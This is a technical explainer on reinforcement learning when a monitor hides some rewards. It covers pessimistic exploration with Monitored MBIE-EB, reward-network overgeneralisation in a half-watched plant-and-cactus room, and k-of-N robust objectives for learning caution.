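Kazemipour and colleagues build the pessimistic assumption into the algorithm. Their agent learns a model of the whole task and plans with it at the start of each episode. The model contains an average environment reward R̄ᵉ, an average monitor reward R̄ᵐ and an estimate of how actions change the state. Each of these can be wrong, so each gets its own bonus. For a pair of joint state s and joint action a whose environment reward the agent has seen at least once, the planner uses

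R(s, a) = R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√N(sᵉ, aᵉ) + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√N(sᵐ, aᵐ) + β/√N(s, a)

N(sᵉ, aᵉ) counts only the times the agent saw the environment reward. The other two counts go up on every try, because the agent always sees the monitor reward and the next state.

If N(sᵉ, aᵉ) is zero, the algorithm replaces the first two terms with the lowest possible environment reward:

R(s, a) = r_min + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√N(sᵐ, aᵐ) + β/√N(s, a)

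The agent remains optimistic about where the action leads and about the monitor's penalty, and is pessimistic only about the reward it has never seen.

For example, suppose a ⊥ cell lies on a short cut to the chest. After entering it, the agent needs one more move and then has to stay on the chest, so the treasure is worth 0.99², or about 0.98. A detour takes six steps longer and is worth 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. Say the agent has entered the cell 25 times with the monitor off and has taken that monitor action 100 times in all. With every β at 0.5 and no bonuses after the first step, the value of the short cut is

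−10 + 0 + 0.5/√100 + 0.5/√25 + 0.98 = −8.87

so the agent takes the detour. Without the substitution, the short cut keeps its optimistic starting value, which was 50 when Kazemipour and colleagues ran MBIE-EB on this grid. It would still be 50 after 25,000 visits.

### Looking for rewards before giving up on them

But the substitution can also make the agent avoid harmless cells. At the start, the agent has seen no rewards, so every action looks as bad as the snake. With a monitor that works 5% of the time, the agent will probably see ⊥ the first time it crosses a harmless cell. It then plans as if the cell gave −10, avoids it and never finds out that the reward is 0. In another test, Kazemipour and colleagues added only the pessimistic substitution to MBIE-EB. This version worked when the monitor was reliable, because one visit was enough to tell whether a reward was visible, but it failed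 when the monitor worked 5% of the time.

Their solution is to alternate between two kinds of episode. In an *optimize* episode, the agent plans with the rewards above. In an *observe* episode, it ignores them and plans with a different reward, which is high wherever it still has a chance of seeing something new:

R_obs(s, a) = U(n) + β_obs/√n

Here n = N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried the pair, and U(n) is an upper bound on the probability that the next try will show the reward. Once the agent has seen that environment reward under any monitor state, the formula no longer includes U.

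The bound comes from a method called KL-UCB. If the true probability is μ, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − μ)ⁿ. The method takes the largest μ for which this chance is at least e^(−c), where c is a constant that sets how sure the agent wants to be. Kazemipour and colleagues compute it numerically, but with no successes so far it has a simple form:

U(n) = 1 − e^(−c/n)

With c = 3, the agent rules out a value of μ when it would make the observed run of failures less than about 5% likely. The upper bound on μ is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and just under 5% after 60. So the agent needs about 60 failed attempts in a cell to rule out that the monitor works there 5% of the time. It never proves that the reward is invisible, but it gradually comes to favour cells it has hardly tried over those where it has failed many times.

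A schedule determines how many observe episodes the agent gets. In the theoretical version, they all come first. In the experiments, the number allowed by episode k is the logarithm of k to base 1.005. This exceeds the number of episodes so far until about episode 1,460, so the agent observes in every episode up to that point. It then observes only occasionally, reaching a total of 1,847 observe episodes by episode 10,000.

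### How long learning takes

Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first performance bound for Mon-MDPs that doesn't require infinite experience. Let V↓ be the value of a policy if every never-visible reward has its minimum value, and V↓\* the best that any policy can achieve on this measure. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, suitable settings ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

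V↓ of the current policy ≥ V↓\* − ε

on all but roughly the following number of steps:

rᵉ(rᵉ + rᵐ) · |S| · |A| · H / [ ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ ]

Here, rᵉ and rᵐ are the largest environment and monitor rewards, |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, and H is the maximum length of an episode. The expression is approximate because it leaves out constants and logarithms, including the dependence on δ. The bad steps need not all come at the beginning.

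The new quantity is ρ, the smallest non-zero probability with which the monitor shows an environment reward. The agent needs a certain number of observed rewards to estimate an average to a given accuracy, and observing each one takes 1/ρ tries on average, or 20 tries at ρ = 5%. No algorithm can avoid this factor. Kazemipour and colleagues show that even when an agent repeatedly chooses among k options and the state never changes, it needs on the order of k/(ρε²) tries to find a nearly best option.

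Rewards that the monitor never shows don't count towards ρ, so a reward that appears once in a million tries can make the bound much larger than one that never appears. To meet the guarantee, the agent has to learn the true average of the rare reward, but it only has to assume the minimum for the one it can never see.

The formula applies when 1/ρ is larger than the number of joint states. Otherwise, the agent needs longer to learn where its actions lead than to learn the rewards, and the proof gives |S|² in place of |S|/ρ.

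The bound is of little use as a forecast. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the factors 1/ε³ and 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone multiply to 10¹³. The settings the theorem requires are just as impractical. For rewards as large as 10, β would have to be in the thousands, whereas Kazemipour and colleagues tuned it by hand for each environment and started it at 0.0005. Their experiments therefore test the algorithm's design, but the theorem doesn't cover the version they ran.

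### Results

On Bottleneck with a reliable monitor, Monitored MBIE-EB learned the minimax-optimal policy and Directed-E² did not. With a monitor that works 5% of the time, Monitored MBIE-EB learned much more slowly but reached the same policy. It visited the ⊥ cells less often as training went on, while Directed-E² kept going back to them. Kazemipour and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs and regularly paused training to test the agent without exploration.

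In this comparison, Directed-E² started with the random reward estimates that its designers recommend, so its failure was predictable. Monitored MBIE-EB still did better in a fairer test that started the estimates at −10, especially with monitors that have more states and actions. In one of these monitors, four experts are available at random and the agent has to ask the right one. Directed-E² tries to visit every combination equally often, even those that don't affect the return, so each additional expert gives it more combinations to visit.

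Knowing the monitor in advance also helps. When Kazemipour and colleagues gave the agent a model of the 5% monitor, it needed about 30% fewer steps on average to find the best policy. It didn't have to learn which rewards it could see or with what probability, so it could avoid wasting attempts on the ⊥ cells and only had to learn the environment. This advantage seems realistic, because someone who installs a sensor usually knows what it covers.

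The broadest comparison uses 48 combinations of environment and monitor from the paper on Directed-E². Monitored MBIE-EB did better in 43 of them and about equally well in the other five. In the River Swim environment, where the agent has to move against a current to reach the best reward, it was clearly ahead even when every reward was visible. But the agent can eventually see every reward in all 48 combinations, so they measure how efficiently it explores and provide little evidence about its caution. The evidence about rewards that stay hidden comes from Bottleneck.

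### What the agent has to assume

Someone has to tell the algorithm the lowest possible reward. In the short-cut example, any minimum above about −0.06 makes the short cut look better than the detour, even without bonuses. A minimum that is too low can also lead to a worse choice. If the only path to the chest crosses a harmless hidden cell, an agent that assumes a reward of −10 there will take the gold instead and get 0.1 rather than 1.

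The agent also avoids hidden rewards when they are good. If the ⊥ cells gave +10, the agent's observations would be the same, and so would its policy. Staying in such a cell for a 50-step episode would earn about 395 after discounting, compared with at most 1 for the chest. This loss doesn't show up in Bottleneck because the hidden cells there are as bad as the agent assumes. Testing a variant with harmless or valuable hidden cells would have shown how much reward the agent loses by being cautious.

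The guarantee also concerns the policy that the agent eventually learns, and we can infer little from it about the harm the agent does while learning. Kazemipour and colleagues write in a plain-language summary that the agent has "preemptively avoided the most catastrophic outcome", but during observe episodes it deliberately enters cells whose reward it has never seen, and the reward it plans with contains no penalty for snakes. This is harmless on a simulated grid, but a robot that explored a stairwell in the same way might be destroyed before it could use its cautious policy.

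Finally, the algorithm relies on separate counts for each state and action, so seeing a thousand snakes elsewhere wouldn't help it estimate the reward of a hidden cell that looks exactly like a snake. In the room with eight plants, which has about 10¹⁷ states, almost every state the agent enters is new. The algorithm would assign nearly every action the minimum reward, so the agent would have no reason to water a dry plant rather than a wet one.

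Kazemipour and colleagues suggest *pseudocounts*, which give a new state a count above zero if it resembles familiar ones. Pseudocounts would let the method run in larger tasks, but they would also weaken its pessimism, because the algorithm substitutes the minimum reward only where the count is exactly zero. A hidden cell that resembles familiar ones would have a count above zero, so the agent would need some other estimate of its reward.

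Mohammedalamen and Bowling, who presented their work at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, use a neural network to make that estimate. They report near-optimal behaviour in some tasks that are unsolvable by the formal definition. This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because the network does well only if the hidden rewards follow the same pattern as the visible ones.

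## A robot watched in only half of the room: right about plants, wrong about cacti

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested their reward network in two rooms where the robot sees its reward only in the left half. In one room, both halves contain the same kind of plant, and the robot waters correctly on both sides. The other room also has cacti in the right half. The robot never sees the penalty for watering a cactus, and it waters the cacti about as often as the plants.

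### Rewards on the left only

The *half-room* environment has the same plants, actions and rewards as the room where the robot could ask to see its reward, but here it can't ask. The monitor shows every reward while the robot is in the left half and returns ⊥ while it is in the right half. The monitor reward is zero everywhere. Each half contains four plants, and the best policy waters all eight when they need it.

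As before, the reward network trains only on visible rewards, so in the right half the Q-network depends entirely on predicted rewards. The Q-network has an extra input that is 1 when the monitor is on and 0 when it is off.

Averaged over ten random seeds, the robot earned about the same reward in each half within 5 million steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small remaining difference to the walls, which make some views from the right half differ from those on the left.

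The views from the two halves may differ more than this suggests. The robot's window extends five cells in each direction. If the walls stand directly around the 10 × 10 cells, the left wall is in view from every cell in the left half and the right wall from none of them. The reverse is true in the right half. The reward network would then have fitted its training data equally well with the rule that watering a dry plant earns +1 only when the left wall is in view, but it learned a rule that also works on the right.

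### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility argument

The half-room is an unsolvable Mon-MDP under Parisi and colleagues' definition, because another room could look and behave the same except that the plants on the right are plastic and watering one gives −1. The robot's observations are the same in both rooms, so it learns the same policy. After watering each of the four plants on the right twice, it has gained 8 there if they are real and lost 8 if they are plastic.

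The robot's success in the real half-room therefore depends on the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some functions that fit the data rather than others. This bias comes largely from design choices. Because the window is centred on the robot, a plant under the robot appears in the same input cell whichever half the robot is in. A rule that depends only on this cell is simple and happens to be correct. If the input had been a map of the room with the robot's coordinates, the network could have distinguished the two halves more easily.

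In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of inputs can matter. They trained a network to compute sin(x) for x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. When the input was x itself, the average error on the test range was 156% of the average size of the correct answers. When the inputs were sin(x) and cos(x), it was 0.3%, though the training errors were about the same. The values of sin(x) and cos(x) repeat every 2π, so every test input also occurs in the training range. Similarly, the robot-centred window gives the network almost the same input for a plant on the right as for one on the left.

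Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what the training data can reveal. Suppose there are two candidate functions whose typical difference within the training range is ε, and a learner sees n values with random noise of standard deviation σ. Any procedure for choosing between the candidates has some probability of being right when the first is true and some probability of being right when the second is true. The lower of these two probabilities is at most

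Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Real and plastic plants give exactly the same rewards on the left, so ε is 0 and the bound is Φ(0) = 1/2, however large n is. The reward network always "chooses" real plants. It is right every time if they are real and never if they are plastic.

### Cacti in the unwatched half

In the *plant-cactus* environment, the left half contains four plants and the right half contains four plants and four cacti. Watering a cactus gives −1. The robot's input does distinguish cacti from plants. Three numbers encode what is in each cell:

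| Cell | Code | Reward for watering |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | [0, 0, 0] | −0.2 |
| Plant | [1, 1, 0] | +1 if dry, −1 if wet |
| Cactus | [0, 1, 1] | −1 |

At first the robot often pours water on the floor, but it soon stops. It learns to water the plants in both halves of the room and waters the cacti at a similar rate. The network's predictions for plants on the right become accurate, but its error on cacti stays high throughout training.

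Mohammedalamen and Bowling don't report the robot's total reward in this room. If cacti start dry and become wet in the same way as plants, a robot that treats plants and cacti alike roughly gains 8 from the plants on the right and loses 8 on the cacti. It would have done about as well by staying out of the right half.

### How the two simpler agents behave

Mohammedalamen and Bowling also tested the agents that count ⊥ as 0 or ignore steps with ⊥ in both rooms:

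| Treatment of ⊥ | Half-room | Plant-cactus room |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Waters plants on both sides | Waters plants on both sides, and cacti |
| Count it as 0 | Waters plants only on the left and often spills water | Avoids plants and cacti on the right and spills water |
| Ignore the step | Waters plants on the left and some on the right, but avoids those near walls | Spills more water and waters plants less consistently than the reward-model agent |

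If ⊥ counts as 0, every action in the right half appears to earn nothing. Watering a dry plant there delays the robot's return to the left, where it can earn visible rewards, so it leaves the plant dry. Pouring water on the floor there seems to carry no penalty, so most of the spilling probably happens on the right, although the published results don't separate spills by side.

This agent avoids the cacti, but it would also avoid them if the hidden reward for watering them were +1 instead of negative. In both rooms, it gives up the reward from the plants on the right.

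The agent that ignores ⊥ generalises to the right half, but less well than the reward-model agent, probably because it has to extrapolate action values instead of rewards. The reward for watering depends on one cell, but the action value also depends on what the robot can do next, which depends on where the other plants and the walls are. The agent's Q-network also trains only on steps with the monitor on, so it never learns how to use the input that marks the monitor as off.

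It isn't clear which of the three agents earned the most in the plant-cactus room. By the rough estimate above, the reward-model agent's net reward on the right is close to zero, so it would do little better there than an agent that did nothing.

### Measuring overgeneralisation

Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure overgeneralisation by comparing the reward network's squared errors on hidden and visible rewards:

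ratio = [ mean of (R̂ − rᵉ)² where the proxy reward is ⊥ ] / [ mean of (R̂ − rᵉ)² where the proxy reward is rᵉ ]

Here R̂ is the predicted reward. Researchers can compute this ratio in a simulation, where they know the hidden rewards, but the robot can't. Mohammedalamen and Bowling interpret a ratio near 1 as effective generalisation, a much larger one as a failure to generalise, and one below 1 as underfitting.

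The reported ratio is 1.004 ± 0.013 for the half-room and 2.05 × 10⁹ ± 6.83 × 10¹³ for the plant-cactus room, each over ten seeds.

The second ratio mostly reflects how accurate the network is on the left. True rewards lie between −1 and +1, and if the predictions do too, no squared error can exceed 4. A ratio of 2 billion then requires a denominator of at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, or a typical error of about 0.00004 per prediction.

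If the mean squared error on the right stays at 0.3 while the error on the left falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the ratio of right to left rises from 3,000 to 30 million. The predictions for cacti haven't changed, and the robot waters just as many of them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling note that the ratio keeps growing as the network becomes more accurate on the left.

The number after the ± is also puzzling. Mohammedalamen and Bowling don't define it, but it can't be the standard deviation of ten ratios with a mean of 2.05 × 10⁹. Ratios of squared errors are never negative, and the standard deviation of ten non-negative numbers is at most √10 times their mean, or about 6.5 × 10⁹ here. The reported value is roughly 10,000 times larger, so either the ± stands for something else or one of the two numbers is wrong.

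A ratio near 1 can also mislead, because a network that predicts every reward equally badly has a ratio of 1. The half-room result is convincing because the errors are close to zero on both sides. In the plant-cactus room, the network is accurate for plants on both sides and inaccurate for cacti, a difference visible in the errors but not in the ratio.

Even the raw error depends on which steps are in the average. If the network predicts +1 for watering a cactus, the squared error is 4, but the scale on the published plot of mean errors ends at 0.4, probably because the average includes many steps on which the robot isn't watering a cactus. The predicted reward for watering a dry cactus would be more useful, because it largely determines whether the robot waters the cactus.

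### A linear illustration

A small linear model shows how such a prediction can arise. It is an illustration, and much simpler than the network in the experiment. It predicts the reward for watering a cell from the three numbers in the cell's code:

predicted reward = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Suppose the robot has watered the floor and dry plants on the left. The floor's code is [0, 0, 0], so b has to be −0.2. A dry plant earns +1 and has the code [1, 1, 0], so −0.2 + w₁ + w₂ = 1, or w₁ + w₂ = 1.2. The weight w₃ could be anything.

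Of all the weights that fit, those with the smallest sum of squares are (0.6, 0.6, 0). For a cactus, with the code [0, 1, 1], the model then predicts

−0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = +0.4

The true reward is −1.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, leads to the same weights if they all start at zero. It changes each weight in proportion to its input. On the left, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so w₁ and w₂ rise together to 0.6. x₃ is always zero there, so w₃ never changes. The weights (0.6, 0.6, −1.4) fit the training data just as well and predict −1 for a cactus, but gradient descent can't reach them from zero.

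The robot also sees how dry each plant is, which may make the error worse. Let a fourth input be 1 for anything dry and 0 for anything wet and for the floor. Watering a wet plant gives −1, so w₁ + w₂ now has to be −0.8. A dry plant gives +1, so the weight for dryness has to be 2. The smallest weights are (−0.4, −0.4, 0, 2), and the prediction for a dry cactus is

−0.2 − 0.4 + 0 + 2 = +1.4

which is higher than for a dry plant. In the left half, everything dry is worth watering, so the model credits dryness with the whole difference between a wet plant and a dry one. For a wet cactus it predicts −0.6. A robot using this model would water each cactus until it was wet and then stop, as it does with plants.

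The real network has more information than the linear model in one respect. Its window includes part of the right half from every cell in the left half, so distant cacti often appear in its input during training. But a cactus a few cells away doesn't affect the reward, so training encourages the network to ignore it. The network may then be more likely to ignore the cactus code when the robot reaches a cactus, although Mohammedalamen and Bowling didn't test this.

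### How networks extrapolate

The networks in the experiment use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews what such networks do outside their training data. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. The outermost regions extend indefinitely, so the network continues the same straight line however far an input lies from the training data. The linear illustration is therefore closer to a real network than it may seem.

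Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training data only if its internal structure matches the process that generated the data. This seems too strict for the watering robot, which only has to choose the right action. If the network predicts 0.9 instead of 1 for a dry plant on the right, the robot still waters it. But their argument helps explain the difference between the two rooms. A rule that depends on dryness and ignores the type of plant matches the true rewards in the half-room but fails when there are cacti.

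*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) relates failures of this kind to *tangent features*, which measure how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Training adjusts the network only along the combinations of tangent features that occur in the training data. In one experiment, a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 had tangent features that separated those digits well but overlapped for the unseen digits 5 to 9. In the linear model, an input's tangent features are x₁, x₂ and x₃, plus a 1 for the constant b. A cactus has x₃ = 1, which never occurs in the training data, so training can't correct that part of the prediction.

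Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often move towards a constant instead of continuing a trend. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average of the training targets. This is probably because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants added at each layer determine most of the output. The pattern held for images and text and for several types of network.

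In one of their tests, a network predicted the reward for each possible response to an image: +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. A network that falls back on these values for unfamiliar images will abstain, which is a sensible default.

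The watering robot could have a worse default. If eight out of ten waterings in its training data earned +1 and the other two went on the floor, the average reward for watering is 0.76. This average rises as the robot gets better at watering plants. A network that defaulted to this average would lead the robot to water anything unfamiliar.

It isn't clear whether the reward network falls back on an average for cacti. Kang and colleagues observed this effect for inputs with many dimensions, but they found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, and can't yet say exactly when it occurs. The robot's input has 6 × 11 × 11 = 726 numbers, and replacing a plant with an equally dry cactus changes only two of them. In these examples, though, the model predicts a positive reward for watering a cactus whether it continues a trend or falls back on an average.

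### Unreachable states and hidden rewards

Mohammedalamen and Bowling compare overgeneralisation to a problem that Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Witty and colleagues divide an agent's possible states into three groups:

- *On-policy* states are those the agent encounters when it follows its learned policy.
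- *Off-policy* states are those it could reach by acting differently.
- *Unreachable* states are valid states that it can't reach from its starting point under any policy.

By their definition, an agent extrapolates well if its value estimates in unreachable states are close to the truth and its actions there are close to optimal. The condition on actions is useful because the overgeneralisation ratio doesn't measure what the agent does. A reward network that predicted −0.2 for watering a cactus would still have a large ratio, but the robot would probably leave the cacti alone.

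Witty and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points for covering lines on a board while avoiding five enemies. They then made small changes to the start of the game. Filling in a single line segment, for example, reduced the agent's reward by an order of magnitude. The agent consistently overestimated the values of off-policy and unreachable states.

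The difficulty also occurs in much simpler tasks. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) tested agents on small grids from starting positions that were unreachable in training. Agents trained with REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy directly, completed at most 28% of the test games, but the paper still concludes that such methods are a better basis for generalisation than Q-learning.

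The robot can reach the cacti, though, and waters them again and again throughout training. It can't learn from these mistakes because it never sees the penalty. An Amidar agent trained on the modified games would see their rewards and could learn from its mistakes. Witty and colleagues trained agents this way to set a benchmark.

This difference affects which remedies are likely to work. In Amidar, starting each training episode with 50 random actions almost doubled the agent's reward in the modified games, while longer training slightly reduced it. The random actions took the agent to a wider variety of states, where it saw its reward as usual. In the right half of the plant-cactus room, random actions would only add steps with ⊥.

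*Explore-Go* (2024) also recommends training on more of the reachable states, arguing that an agent then learns to ignore irrelevant differences, such as background colour, and so copes better with states it could never have reached. In the half-room, the robot should likewise ignore which wall it sees, but among cacti it should notice that the plant is different. It can't learn from the visible rewards which of these differences matters.

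### What would correct the prediction

The most direct remedy is to let the robot see rewards for cacti. If it watered one cactus on the left and saw a reward of −1, the linear model without the dryness input would also have to satisfy −0.2 + w₂ + w₃ = −1. The smallest weights that fit all three rewards are about (1.07, 0.13, −0.93), and they correctly predict the rewards for floor, plants and cacti. A neural network would probably need more than one example, but it would not necessarily need a camera that covers the whole room.

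Aguilar and colleagues calculate how much data from just outside the training range a learner needs to choose between two candidates. If the candidates differ by Δ there and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best test on n new observations is right with probability Φ(√n · Δ / 2σ). Suppose watering a cactus earns either +1 or −1 on average, so Δ = 2, and σ is also 2. The test is then right 69% of the time with one visible reward and about 98% of the time with 16. In the experiment the rewards have no noise, so one is enough to rule out +1.

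Different input features could also help. Suppose the code for a plant is [1, 0, 0] and the code for a cactus is [0, 0, 1]. Without a dryness input, the linear model predicts −0.2 for a cactus, the same as for the floor. This prediction is still wrong by 0.8, but the robot wouldn't water the cactus. If dryness is a separate input, the problem returns, because the dryness weight of 2 raises the prediction for a dry cactus to +1.8. The designers would have to give dry plants and dry cacti separate codes. The robot would then also not water an unfamiliar fern, because the fern would share no input features with the plants in the training data.

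Good features also need a suitable model. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to the curve x² on a short range and tested them on a longer one. After they took logarithms of both the input and the output, which turns the curve into a straight line, a linear model had an error of 3.2%, compared with 83.3% for a neural network.

Designers who know that cacti shouldn't get water can also build that knowledge in by starting w₃ at −1.4 instead of 0. Training won't change it, and the linear model without the dryness input predicts −1 for a cactus from the beginning. This is harder to do in a deep network, which has no single weight for cacti. Designers who don't know what the robot will encounter can instead make it cautious about anything unfamiliar, as Mohammedalamen and Bowling do in a later experiment.

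More training on the same data doesn't correct the prediction. In the linear model, w₃ stays the same whether training runs for ten steps or ten million. More data from the left half doesn't help either, because it contains no rewards for watering cacti. Researchers also can't detect the problem by holding back some of the visible rewards as a test set, since the correct reward function and the wrong one predict the same values for all of them.

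### A decline late in training

In longer runs, the robot's reward began to fall in both halves of the room after 5 to 7 million steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tentatively attribute this to plasticity loss, which they also suggest as the explanation for a similar decline in the room where the robot could ask to see its reward. They suspect that Mon-MDPs are particularly prone to plasticity loss because two networks learn at once, and the Q-network has to keep adjusting to the reward network's predictions.

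Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for plasticity loss. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, identify two ways training can get stuck. Some units saturate, so training no longer changes them. Others become copies of each other and keep changing together, which leaves the network with fewer distinct units. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, study how the gradients that drive learning weaken. Their remedy, Sample Weight Decay, is meant for agents that learn from stored experience, as the watering robot does.

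*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of plasticity loss. A network may become unable to fit new targets, or it may still fit them but generalise poorly to new inputs. The robot's performance fell on both sides of the room, but if the reward network had begun to generalise poorly, performance should have fallen mainly on the right, where it depends on extrapolated rewards.

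The reward network's errors in the half-room also converged to near zero on both sides over the 10 million steps plotted. If these errors come from the same kind of run as the decline, the reward predictions were still accurate when the robot's performance fell, so the fault more likely lies in the Q-network.

The evidence for plasticity loss is weak in any case. According to *AltNet* (2025), its precise cause is unknown, so researchers usually infer it from an agent's performance. But performance can also fall for other reasons, such as unstable Q-learning or stored recent experience that has become too uniform.

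One way to test the explanation would be to stop after 7 million steps and train a new Q-network on the same stored experience and predicted rewards. If the new network recovered the lost performance while the old one did not, plasticity loss would be a plausible cause. If the new network also did badly, the problem would more likely be in the data or the training method.

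## Learning to be cautious in unfamiliar situations

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent can become cautious without anyone telling it which actions are safe. The agent first learns in familiar situations, where it sees every reward. It then has to act in new situations without further feedback, so it can't learn from its mistakes. The agent trains many reward models and prefers behaviour that still looks acceptable under the most pessimistic of them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling later adapted the method to Mon-MDPs.

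### Safety rules written in advance

Designers often write safety into a task as a constrained MDP. Besides the reward r, the agent receives a cost c for anything the designers consider unsafe, and they set a limit d on the total:

maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

subject to: expected value of c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ≤ d

A watering robot might receive a penalty of 1 whenever it pours water near a socket. Such penalties work well for hazards the designers have thought of. Mohammedalamen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. The designers could have added a penalty for driving fast on snow, but they can't list every hazard a car will encounter.

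Another approach is to detect unfamiliar situations. "Knows what it knows" algorithms sort situations into known and unknown, but someone still has to decide what the agent should do in the unknown ones.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead define caution as an aversion to the epistemic uncertainty that remains after training. They expect this aversion to produce behaviour that people would recognise as cautious, such as asking for oversight or staying where mistakes do little harm. Many existing risk-averse methods respond to aleatoric uncertainty, so they would make an agent avoid a gamble even if it knew the exact odds. These methods would also have no effect in a task without randomness, however unfamiliar it was.

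### An ensemble of reward models

The agent represents its epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same rewards. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different order. The networks learn to make similar predictions for familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. The agent treats each network as one sample from its belief about the reward function, because exact Bayesian inference would take far too much computation.

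In the linear cactus model from the half-watched room, the disagreement comes from the parts of the random starting weights that training leaves unchanged. The model's prediction for a cactus is −0.2 + w₂ + w₃, where −0.2 is the reward for watering the floor. Suppose its three weights start at normally distributed random values with mean 0 and standard deviation s. A dry plant earns +1, so training always brings w₁ + w₂ to 1.2, but it preserves the initial difference between w₁ and w₂ and never changes w₃. After training, w₂ averages 0.6 and w₃ averages 0, so the prediction for a cactus has a mean of −0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = +0.4 across the ensemble and a standard deviation of √(0.5 + 1) · s, or about 1.22s.

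The lowest of 20 such predictions is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. If s is 0.5, the lowest prediction is 0.4 − 1.87 × 0.61, or about −0.74, and a robot that acted on it would leave the cactus alone. If s is 0.1, the lowest prediction is 0.4 − 1.87 × 0.12, or about +0.17, and the robot would water the cactus, even though both ensembles fit the training data perfectly.

An agent also has to be certain about an option to find it attractive. The preprint *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) explains how an agent can become certain about an action that always earns the same reward. If training favours small weights, the weights leading to that action's output shrink towards zero, and the prediction comes from a constant. All networks then predict the same reward for the action, even for inputs they have never seen. The image experiments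 didn't explicitly penalise large weights, so the preference for small ones would have to come from the training procedure itself.

### Averaging the worst k of N

The agent now needs a rule for choosing a policy when its reward models disagree. Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, proposed the *k-of-N* objective. To score a policy π, draw N reward functions from the belief, compute the policy's return under each, and average the k lowest returns:

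score of π = expected value of [ v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎ + … + v₍k₎ ] / k

Here v₍₁₎ is the lowest return, v₍₂₎ the second lowest, and so on. The expectation is over repeated draws of N reward functions. The score is the policy's average return when k = N, and close to its worst-case return when k = 1 and N is large.

The *k*-of-N objective is closely related to *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR at 10% is the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. As N grows, *k*-of-N approaches CVaR at the fraction k/N. The simpler *value at risk* at 10% is only the boundary of the worst 10%, so it doesn't distinguish a bad outcome beyond the boundary from a ruinous one. Value at risk is also NP-hard to optimise in general, which means that no fast method is known or expected.

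For small N the two can differ considerably. Suppose a policy's return is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, depending on the reward function. Its k-of-N score is then (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)), and its CVaR is k/(2N):

| Setting | k-of-N score | CVaR at k/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| 1-of-10 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 5-of-10 | 0.273 | 0.250 |
| 10-of-10 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100-of-1000 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

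1-of-10 is less pessimistic than CVaR at 10% because ten draws have only about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one from the worst tenth.

### Pessimism about a policy and pessimism about each state

The objective ranks reward functions by the return of the whole policy. Another kind of pessimism assumes the worst in each state separately, and the two can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose an agent will pass through two states, A and B, and its belief contains two reward samples. Under sample 1, one action earns +1 in A and −1 in B. Sample 2 swaps these two rewards. An alternative course of action earns −0.5 in total under each sample.

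| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Worst sample for the policy | Worst value in each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the action in A and B | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Take the alternative | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An agent pessimistic about the policy takes the action, because 0 is better than −0.5. An agent pessimistic about each state takes the alternative to avoid a loss of 2, which doesn't occur under either sample. If one of the samples is correct, this second agent loses 0.5 unnecessarily. It would be better off only if the true reward were low in both states, a possibility the belief leaves out.

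Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) similarly distinguish a static objective from earlier methods that build robustness into the dynamic-programming equations, which compute values one step at a time. The two kinds of pessimism give the same result when every combination of rewards is possible, as in the Bottleneck grid, where the agent substitutes the minimum for each reward it has never seen. They can differ for an ensemble, which rules out some combinations because each network predicts rewards for all states at once.

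### Finding a robust policy

Scoring a policy is easy, but there are too many to score them all, so Chen and Bowling turn the search for the best one into a game. N reward functions are drawn at random, an adversary picks the k that are worst for the agent's policy, and one of those k is selected at random. The agent plays without knowing which was selected. A policy that does as well as possible against this adversary has the highest k-of-N score.

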